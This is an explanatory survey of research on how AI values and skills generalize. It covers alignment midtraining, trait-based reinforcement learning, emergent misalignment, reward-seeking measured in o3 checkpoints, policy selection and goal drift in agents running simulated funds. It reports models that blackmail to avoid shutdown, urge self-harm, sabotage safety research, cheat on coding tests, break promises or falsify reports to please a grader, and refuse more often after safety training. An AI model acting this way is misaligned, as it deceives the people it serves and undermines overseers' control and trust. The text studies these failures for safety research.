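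These models were small, and even the textbook questions had the same two-option format. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a trial with a larger model and more varied tests. Alignment midtraining means training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs, between pretraining and the final stages of training. The researchers used three copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs and another on 230,000 documents about misbehaving ones. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, without safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

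| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions and programming contests | No significant difference between the three models |
| Multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, some of them the source of the documents | The model with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents worst, with a smaller gap on the textbook questions |
| Chat, including real ChatGPT conversations that tend to produce deceptive replies | The two models with documents scored similarly on all but two tests, and each did better on one of those |
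| Agentic tasks, including coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating | No significant difference on average |

The three models differed in conduct on the multiple-choice questions but not in their science and programming scores, so those scores were no evidence about conduct. On the agentic tasks, however, the models' average conduct did not differ. The skill tests also resembled the reasoning training, so they don't show that skills survived a shift as large as the one from stories about AIs to agentic work.

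Two results fit better with the idea that skills and values go together. The models' conduct improved during reasoning training on all but one of the chat tests, although that training rewarded only correct solutions. The models trained on extra documents also did at least as well as the third model on every chat test, even when the documents were about misbehaving AIs. OpenAI suggests that any training text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model. Some of the improvement during reasoning training may be in skill rather than values, since one of the chat tests counts factual errors as well as harmful answers.

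### Rewarding good conduct in a twentieth of the data

Three months later, another OpenAI team reported much wider transfer in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026). The team defined 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, from medicine to engineering, and each conversation had criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about a supplement for Crohn's disease and asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real. Under the criteria, the assistant should withdraw the claim and not invent another source.

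The researchers replaced 5 per cent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that met the criteria. They compared this model with one trained on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computing power. The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the trait dataset, and the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

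A narrower version used only conversations about health. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 non-health tests, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent. On a general test of misalignment, the gain was only 3.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Skills did not suffer in the main experiment:

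| Test | Ordinary training | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition maths | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software engineering were statistically significant. Conduct and skill therefore improved together, as the correlation claim predicts, but the cause is unclear. A model that cheats less might solve more programming tasks properly, or the two training runs might have differed for unrelated reasons.

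In a further experiment, the reward mattered more than the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model with trait training refused in 23.9 per cent of cases on the alignment tests, and the other model in 13.2 per cent. Refusing is sometimes the right response, but it is a less impressive kind of transfer than answering well. In cases where both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of the 20 tests measured the traits it had trained on. The average gain on the other 13 was about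 0.06, and it was close to zero on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning.

The gains were also smaller on realistic material. The average improvement was 3.6 points on the 16 of 53 outside tests that drew on data from real use of OpenAI's products, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have behaved better partly because it recognised tests or had learned to please whatever was grading it. But it improved on 14 of the 16 realistic tests, which suggests that at least some of the change would carry over to ordinary use.

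### Why the two results differ

The two OpenAI studies shared several tests, including those for scheming, impossible coding tasks and compliance with the company's rules for its models, so the choice of tests is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The training differed in at least three ways, and neither study tested their effects separately. First, the midtraining documents described what other AIs did, whereas the trait training rewarded the model's own answers. Second, the documents came before a long period of reinforcement learning that never rewarded good conduct, while the trait conversations were part of reinforcement learning. Third, the documents were mostly about dramatic choices by fictional AIs, while the conversations were about practical problems that users might bring.

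Work at Anthropic suggests that training on documents can have a lasting effect under other conditions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used test scenarios in which an AI agent can protect itself or its assigned goal by unethical means. In one, the agent learns that it will be shut down and has information it could use for blackmail. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

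That reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas the reinforcement learning in OpenAI's experiment rewarded only correct solutions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) points to the same explanation. It found that midtraining helped when later training fully specified the intended behaviour, but that even small errors in the later training could undo the benefit. When a model read about a whole set of rules and later trained on only some of them, it did not strongly apply the others. The amount of text seems a less likely explanation. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens (word fragments) and wondered whether that was too few, but Anthropic saw a clear effect from 14 million tokens of stories. However, Anthropic measured this before any reinforcement learning.

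Kutasov and colleagues also found that the similarity of training data to the test poorly predicted how well the training would transfer. Training a model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test scenarios, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant's answers also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A dataset a small fraction of the size did just as well, although its conversations were structured differently, with the user facing the ethical dilemma and the assistant giving advice. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

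A low rate of misconduct on a test can mean very different things depending on how the developers achieved it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on scenarios like the test.

### When narrow training changes conduct everywhere

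Bad conduct can spread from a narrow source too. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

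Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number with far less information than a written answer.

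To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's internal activity into features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They argue that a model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice makes it act more like a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites other work in which separately trained models underwent nearly the same internal change. Training on about 200 examples of good code was enough to remove the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code.

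Developers can cause a similar effect by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that were given text about ways to exploit flaws in a reward and then trained in environments with such flaws. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models learned to cheat and at about the same point began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

The training examples or rewards were themselves wrong, so none of this is goal misgeneralization as defined earlier. But it suggests that a model's conduct in one area depends partly on the same things as its conduct in others. The health-only experiment suggests that this can also help developers. If so, good conduct in several unrelated areas is some evidence of good conduct in another.

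However, the areas are only loosely linked. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not generally malicious.

### What happened to the skills

If a model became malicious and incompetent at the same time, emergent misalignment would be a case of skills and values failing together. Mostly this does not happen. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets that can cause the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. They express the change in each as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

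change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 20 per cent of its answers before and 60 per cent after, the change would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The table shows averages over all the datasets. The capability column combines tests of science knowledge, maths and instruction-following. The last column shows the change in the share of answers that made sense.

| Model | Change in bad behaviour | Capability (points) | Coherent answers (points) |
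|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models kept their capability scores to within two points, but four of those six behaved considerably worse. Checking Llama-3.3-70B only for lost skills would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Most of the apparent tendency for goals and skills to degrade together comes from one model, Ministral. The correlation between the change in bad behaviour and the change in capability is about −0.66 across all eight models, but only about −0.24 without Ministral.

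The last column complicates this, because most of the models gave many more confused or rambling answers after training, even when they could still solve maths problems. The researchers scored conduct only on coherent answers, so incoherence can't directly inflate the misconduct figures, but the remaining answers may not have been typical. Some bad behaviours also overlap with skill. For example, a false statement counts as hallucination whether the model has become careless with the truth or has forgotten the fact. Qwen3.8-27B may not be unusually resistant either, since the training method changed only some parts of its atypical architecture.

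Two other studies also tested skills, to avoid mistaking damage to the model for misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), training a model against its own beliefs made it misaligned, but its score on a broad knowledge test stayed within about one point of the original model's. It scored five to eight points lower on instruction following than a model trained on true statements. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared models on eight capability tests after training that causes emergent misalignment, and most scores stayed within a narrow band.

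These results strongly contradict the sufficiency claim. They count less against the evidence claim, because researchers chose the training data to produce misconduct, and a developer would not normally use such data. They do show that a language model's conduct can change without any damage to its knowledge or reasoning.

### Do more capable models behave better?

The correlation claim is about many systems, so another way to test it is to compare existing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this with 26 chat models. It combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the 12 tests. The paper then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on various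 safety tests, all scored so that higher meant safer.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
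| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The first three correlations are as high as those between ordinary capability tests, which averaged 0.675. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety tests like these largely measure capability. They call it safetywashing when a company trains a larger model and presents its better score on such a test as progress on safety.

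ETHICS measures whether a model can identify what people consider right, while the sycophancy test and MACHIAVELLI measure what it tends to do. Soares drew the same distinction, though Ren and colleagues warn against relying on it without measuring each test's correlation with capability. The more capable models did worse on both tests of behaviour, but two tests are too few to show that capable models generally behave worse. Treating the high correlation between ETHICS scores and capability as evidence that values improve with skill would count skill twice, much like measuring the robots' goals by counting deliveries.

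The 2024 models are also old, and developers have since worked on some of these faults. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on their trait tests rose from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking. Skills also rose, so conduct and capability were positively correlated across these models. Greater skill may have led to better conduct, or OpenAI may have improved the two by separate means. Researchers can test which explanation is right by changing only one part of the training, but not by comparing finished models.

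### Does good conduct on one test predict good conduct on another?

If models had good or bad values that affected everything they did, those that did well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 tests, covering subjects such as deception, cheating and sycophancy. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random 10,000 times, the average almost always fell between −0.019 and 0.029.

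If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of this size means that a model in the top half on one alignment test has about a 54 per cent chance of being in the top half on another, compared with 50 per cent if the tests were unrelated. With the average correlation of 0.675 that Ren and colleagues found between capability tests, the chance would be about 74 per cent. The two studies used different models, and OpenAI's models may be too similar to one another to show strong correlations. Even so, the contrast suggests that capability scores predict one another much better than alignment scores do.

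Capability explains some of the weak correlation between alignment tests. The researchers gave each model a capability score based on science, maths and programming tests, and subtracted the part of each alignment result that this score predicted. The average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, which was still above chance.

The correlation also varied widely between pairs of tests. Results agreed closely between two tests of sycophancy, and between two tests of whether a model notices that it lacks information. But results on two tests of cheating, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, were not strongly correlated. When the researchers used the main pattern in the other 32 tests to predict how the models would rank on the remaining one, the average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288. A broad set of conduct tests therefore predicts an untested kind of conduct better than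 a single test does, but not well enough to replace testing it directly.

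## Reinforcement learning on language models and the goal of pleasing the grader

Reasoning training builds many of a language model's skills, and it usually rewards only the model's answers, not how it reached them. A model can therefore earn full reward in a way its developers did not want.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a language-model version of the experiment where the coin was always at the end of the level. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions where A was always the right answer, then used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on them. Solving the problem and choosing A therefore always earned the same reward. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same questions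 with the options shuffled. The final test had 135 new problems with the right answer in random positions.

After training with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67 per cent of the test right and chose A 33 per cent of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right, roughly the score for always choosing A. Larger models did not always avoid this drop in accuracy. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent.

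These models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and some of their wrong answers followed correct maths, so accuracy alone understates their skill. In 19 per cent of test questions, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right number in its reasoning and then chose a wrong option. This never happened in the copies trained on shuffled options. When another language model judged the reasoning, the figures were 66 and 6 per cent. The true rate is uncertain because the two checks disagree so much, but both found a much lower rate in the copies trained on shuffled options. In one answer, the model explicitly rejected option A in its reasoning and then chose it.

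The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic, management and similar topics, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after ordinary training. Given a choice between something harmful and honest work, it chose the harmful option in 84 per cent of samples when that option was A, and never when it was B. Someone who had seen only the samples with the harmful option as A might have concluded that maths training had given the model bad values.

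Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for another 200 steps with shuffled options. The mismatch between reasoning and answer almost disappeared in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it still occurred in about 18 per cent of questions, with large differences between training runs. Two of that model's three runs still chose A for about 84 per cent of the questions on other subjects, and two runs of a Llama model did so for 76 and 72 per cent. A developer who checked only the maths could therefore have wrongly concluded that some models had lost the habit. The habit may have been unusually strong because the first stage of training asked for a single letter with no reasoning.

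### Choosing among policies a model already has

Why would a model that can solve the problems learn to choose A instead? Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer one possible mechanism, which they call policy selection. They treat a language model as a weighted mixture of policies. If policy i has weight w_i, then

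probability of an answer = Σ_i w_i × (probability of that answer under policy i)

On this picture, reinforcement learning may leave the policies themselves alone and change only their weights. Each weight depends on an adjustable score η_i:

w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j)

Let r_i be the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks, and R the average for the whole mixture. Training that follows the gradient (the direction in which reward rises fastest) changes the scores at the rate

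change in η_i = w_i × (r_i − R)

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with a lower reward than the best one eventually disappears. If several policies tie for best, r_i − R is the same for all of them and only w_i differs, so the policy that is already most common grows fastest and increases its lead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers programming requests in one of three ways. At first it fumbles 70 per cent of requests and earns nothing. In 20 per cent it writes whatever it expects the grader to reward, and in 10 per cent it tries to do what the user wants. The grader in training rewards exactly what users want, so both of these policies always earn 1 point. The average reward is 0.3, which means that the score of the grader-pleasing policy rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14, and that of the intended policy at 0.07. Following the equation forward gives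 these shares:

| Average reward | Fumbles the task | Tries to please the grader | Tries to help the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 75.1% | 14.9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 92.5% | 6.5% |

The intended policy earns full reward throughout, but its share eventually falls because the grader-pleasing policy displaces it. If the two policies had swapped starting shares, the average reward would have followed the same curve, but the model would have ended up trying to help the user 92.5 per cent of the time. A developer watching the reward could not tell these two training runs apart.

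How much an early lead grows depends on the training method. Under a variant called natural gradient ascent, the weights follow an equation from evolutionary game theory in which policies that earn equal reward keep their original ratio. The grader-pleasing policy would therefore stay twice as common as the intended one. Neither method favours a policy because it is the intended one.

Chance also affects which policy wins, because real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. In simulations in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, two equally rewarded policies began with equal shares, and luck in the first few steps often decided which one took over. In another case, honest attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and cheating always works. A model that rarely cheats at the start first learns to do the task honestly, but with enough further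 training it switches to cheating. Good habits from earlier training can therefore decide between equally rewarded policies, but in this simple model they only delay the switch when another policy earns more reward.

### Alice and Bob

To demonstrate policy selection in a real language model, Barzdukas and colleagues first needed a model with known policies. They wrote two characters' answers to multiple-choice science questions, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. They then trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate both characters. The trained model began about half of its answers with "I am Alice" and half with "I am Bob".

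They then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name the model answered under. The model soon answered as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma's 0.65. On identical questions labelled B, it fell from 0.40 to zero because the model now refused them all. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

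The questions were the same, so the drop in accuracy cannot be due to lost knowledge of science. But the researchers built in this failure by giving the model no policy that answered both kinds of question, so training could not have selected one. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can work by selecting among policies, but not whether ordinary language models contain policies like Alice and Bob, or how often training would pick a bad one.

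The effect persisted across several variations, including a model with 27 billion parameters and a version in which the two kinds of task were reading comprehension and science, with no artificial topic labels. A further experiment imitated a company that keeps retraining its model on recent work. Each question was assigned a year from 2024 to 2027, and each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions, and then on 2026 questions, ended the refusals for those years, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. As before, none of the policies the researchers had supplied answered 2027 questions.

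### A proxy that moves with the goal

In CoinRun, developers could separate the coin from the end of the level by moving the coin. Separating a grader's approval from the intended goal is harder. A delivery robot might head for wherever it expects the company to award the point. If the company moves the red door in some of the training buildings, the point moves too, and the robot goes to the right place every time. It would behave differently from a robot with the intended goal only if the company scored a run wrongly or stopped scoring, or if the robot was mistaken about the scoring.

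In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in language models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader might be another model that scores answers or a program that runs tests on code. The definition covers models that pursue approval for its own sake and those that pursue it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining.

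A model can earn a lot of reward without being a reward-seeker, as the CoinRun agent did without any idea of a score. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker might behave perfectly if it thinks good behaviour earns reward.

Some models reason openly about graders. Højmark and colleagues describe a checkpoint (saved copy) of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run. When a user asked for a random odd number, the model noticed stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. But such reasoning is a poor basis for measurement, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Telling a model in the prompt what the grader prefers does not work well either, because a capable model may suspect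 a test.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The researchers instead changed what models believed through training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. For example, the grader might favour list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users favour longer loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code for ordinary tasks, and the researchers calculated

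grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

If the shares were 70 and 40 per cent, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI systems behaved, so they gave the models no example to imitate.

Giving the parties opposite preferences proved necessary. In early trials, the documents covered only one party's preferences. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. A model might similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. It would then change its style to help users, and the researchers would mistake this for reward-seeking.

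To check the method, they trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

### Results from o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

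They then replaced coding style with a choice that matters for safety. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it cannot finish its task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

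| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A tester who saw only the column for a grader that rewards honesty would conclude that the model became more honest during training. The other column shows how much that honesty depended on the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

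In this run, training intended to improve skills appears to have changed the goal as well. In the CoinRun experiments, more practice at running and jumping did not make an agent pursue coins more or less. A language model, however, can learn that its work is being scored, and working out what the grader rewards may itself be a useful skill. If some of the rewards in the o3 run were flawed, pleasing the grader would also have earned more reward than helping users, and the result would be partly due to misspecified reward.

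Training a model to cheat also made it side with the grader more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in coding tasks. That model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 changed much less after similar training, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

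Højmark and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The method measures reward-seeking only on the kind of task tested, and a model that watches for graders when it writes code may not do so in conversation. The upward trend in the o3 run was stronger on some tests than on others. The documents about different parties could also differ in unnoticed ways, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled their content. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made the model think more about honesty in general, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either copy's rate alone. The models tested were also unfinished checkpoints, not the o3 that OpenAI released.

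In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to another model, Olmo 3, and did not find the increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reward-seeking may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model receives, which tasks it is trained on, or how capable it already is. With one positive and one negative result for ordinary skill training, it is too early to say that such training generally increases reward-seeking.

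If a model seeks reward, it has good reason to perform competently on new tasks, so skills that carry over to those tasks are weak evidence that it has the intended goal. It also has reason to do well on tests of its conduct if it believes the tester rewards good conduct. Training it on its failures may not help much, because it can respond by learning what the grader rewards in those cases.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

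In the grid worlds, training on more levels that separated the goal from a proxy gave agents the right goal. More varied training could instead encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 blog post, explores this with a mathematical model in which a system either reasons about how to get reward or uses a local method suited to the task. Either approach can eventually earn full reward. Which one becomes dominant depends on how much better one is at the start, how fast each improves, and how much practice in one environment carries over to others.

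A simplified version with invented numbers shows how variety comes in. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in a share p of its attempts, and those attempts earn 0.2 points more on average than the rest. The equation for η implies that

change in log[p / (1 − p)] = 2 × p × (1 − p) × 0.2

The advantage lasts for 25 units of training time, until the local method catches up. If p starts at 1 per cent, training on a single task raises it only to about 1.1 per cent, because such a rare kind of reasoning receives little reinforcement.

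Now suppose the model trains on many tasks at once. Reasoning about the grader is useful in all of them, so each task also raises p on every other task, half as strongly as on itself. The local methods do not carry over between tasks. With 21 tasks, the push on p is 11 times as strong as with one, and p passes 50 per cent before the local methods catch up. If p starts at 0.1 per cent, this takes 202 tasks. *Physics of RL* also finds that reward-seeking can start rarer and still take over if training is varied enough. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the number of environments needed rises in a nearly straight line as the initial share of reward-seeking falls.

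The post describes some of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task by local methods does nothing to improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward. It proposes checking its model on small language models in which researchers can measure or set each quantity. One reader suggested adding a penalty for learning each skill, which could favour either approach.

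Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and is not reward-seeking. The same is true of "work out what the user wants and do it". Training on varied tasks favours general strategies over task-specific habits, but it does not determine which general strategy wins. Helping users and pleasing the grader earn the same reward unless the grader makes mistakes the model can predict, in which case pleasing the grader earns more. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that all do as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It suggests that some training techniques could let the intended motives earn nearly as much reward.

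Other researchers have tried to replace such toy models with measurements. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it correlates with reproductive success. In a small simulated policy, a trait that had no effect on reward became more common if it tended to accompany good answers and less common if it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that appeared in no answers could not spread. The paper then tests how well the equation tracks traits in small language models during reinforcement learning.

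In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a related framework, trait selection decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which gives researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

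As with the coin in CoinRun, more varied training improves a model's goal only if it includes cases where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. For a reward-seeker, those would be cases where the grader's verdict differs from what people want. Developers cannot easily reward the right behaviour in those cases, because the reward comes from the grader.

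## Long tasks and deployed agents

A task can take a system outside its training range even if no one changes the environment. As a language model agent works, its context grows to include its instructions, all its actions and their results. After hours of work, this text may look unlike anything in the agent's training. Very hard tasks can have a similar effect, because the agent has to try things that easier tasks never required.

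"Goal drift" is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over a long task. The goal comes from written instructions, so drift is not necessarily goal misgeneralization. But training may not determine whether a model learns to follow its instructions or to continue the pattern of the preceding text. The two usually lead to the same behaviour in a short conversation.

### A fund manager under pressure

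Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. As it traded from quarter to quarter, news articles and emails pushed it towards a competing goal, such as higher profits, but never told it to change goals. The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure:

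drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − share with pressure

An agent that invested 80 per cent of its budget in suitable companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure had a drift of 0.2.

When the instructions only told the agents to maximise profits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted by more than 0.9, while the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini drifted by 0.5 to 0.6. Drift fell sharply when the instructions also said that profit was the only goal and that the agent should ignore emissions. The stronger models may therefore have treated the emails as information about what the fund wanted, which is closer to misreading an instruction than to abandoning it.

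In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking, although it was sometimes slow to sell shares it already held. In this version, the most capable agents also kept to their goal best.

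The study didn't test trading skill separately, so it doesn't show directly whether skill fell as drift rose. When the researchers asked the agents to describe their goals at the end of each run, GPT-4o mini named a goal close to profit in most cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's answers are slight evidence that its goal had changed, because an agent that had merely become bad at trading would probably still have named its original goal.

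One test of what causes drift did not separate goal from skill. Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of strings. They took this as tentative evidence that agents copy patterns in the preceding text. But an agent that copied the random strings could not trade at all, and it would receive the maximum drift score for not trading.

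### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and, for comparison, GPT-4o mini. All except GPT-4o mini resisted the pressure almost perfectly for 30 quarters. In another test, the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

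Their measure describes the agent's current holdings:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable shares − money in unsuitable shares) / total budget

An agent that holds only suitable shares scores 0, and one that holds only unsuitable shares scores 1. An agent that held only cash would score 0.5, so in a single run, a score near 1 is stronger evidence than a middling score that the agent competently pursued the competing goal.

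Some middling scores came from agents that still had the right goal. In one test, several models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but they also describe such models as aware of the correct goal but seemingly unable to pursue it effectively. The delivery robot that turns towards the red door and catches on a chair fails in a similar way. In another test, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the instructions stated explicitly that its budget included the shares it already held, which suggests that it had misunderstood the task.

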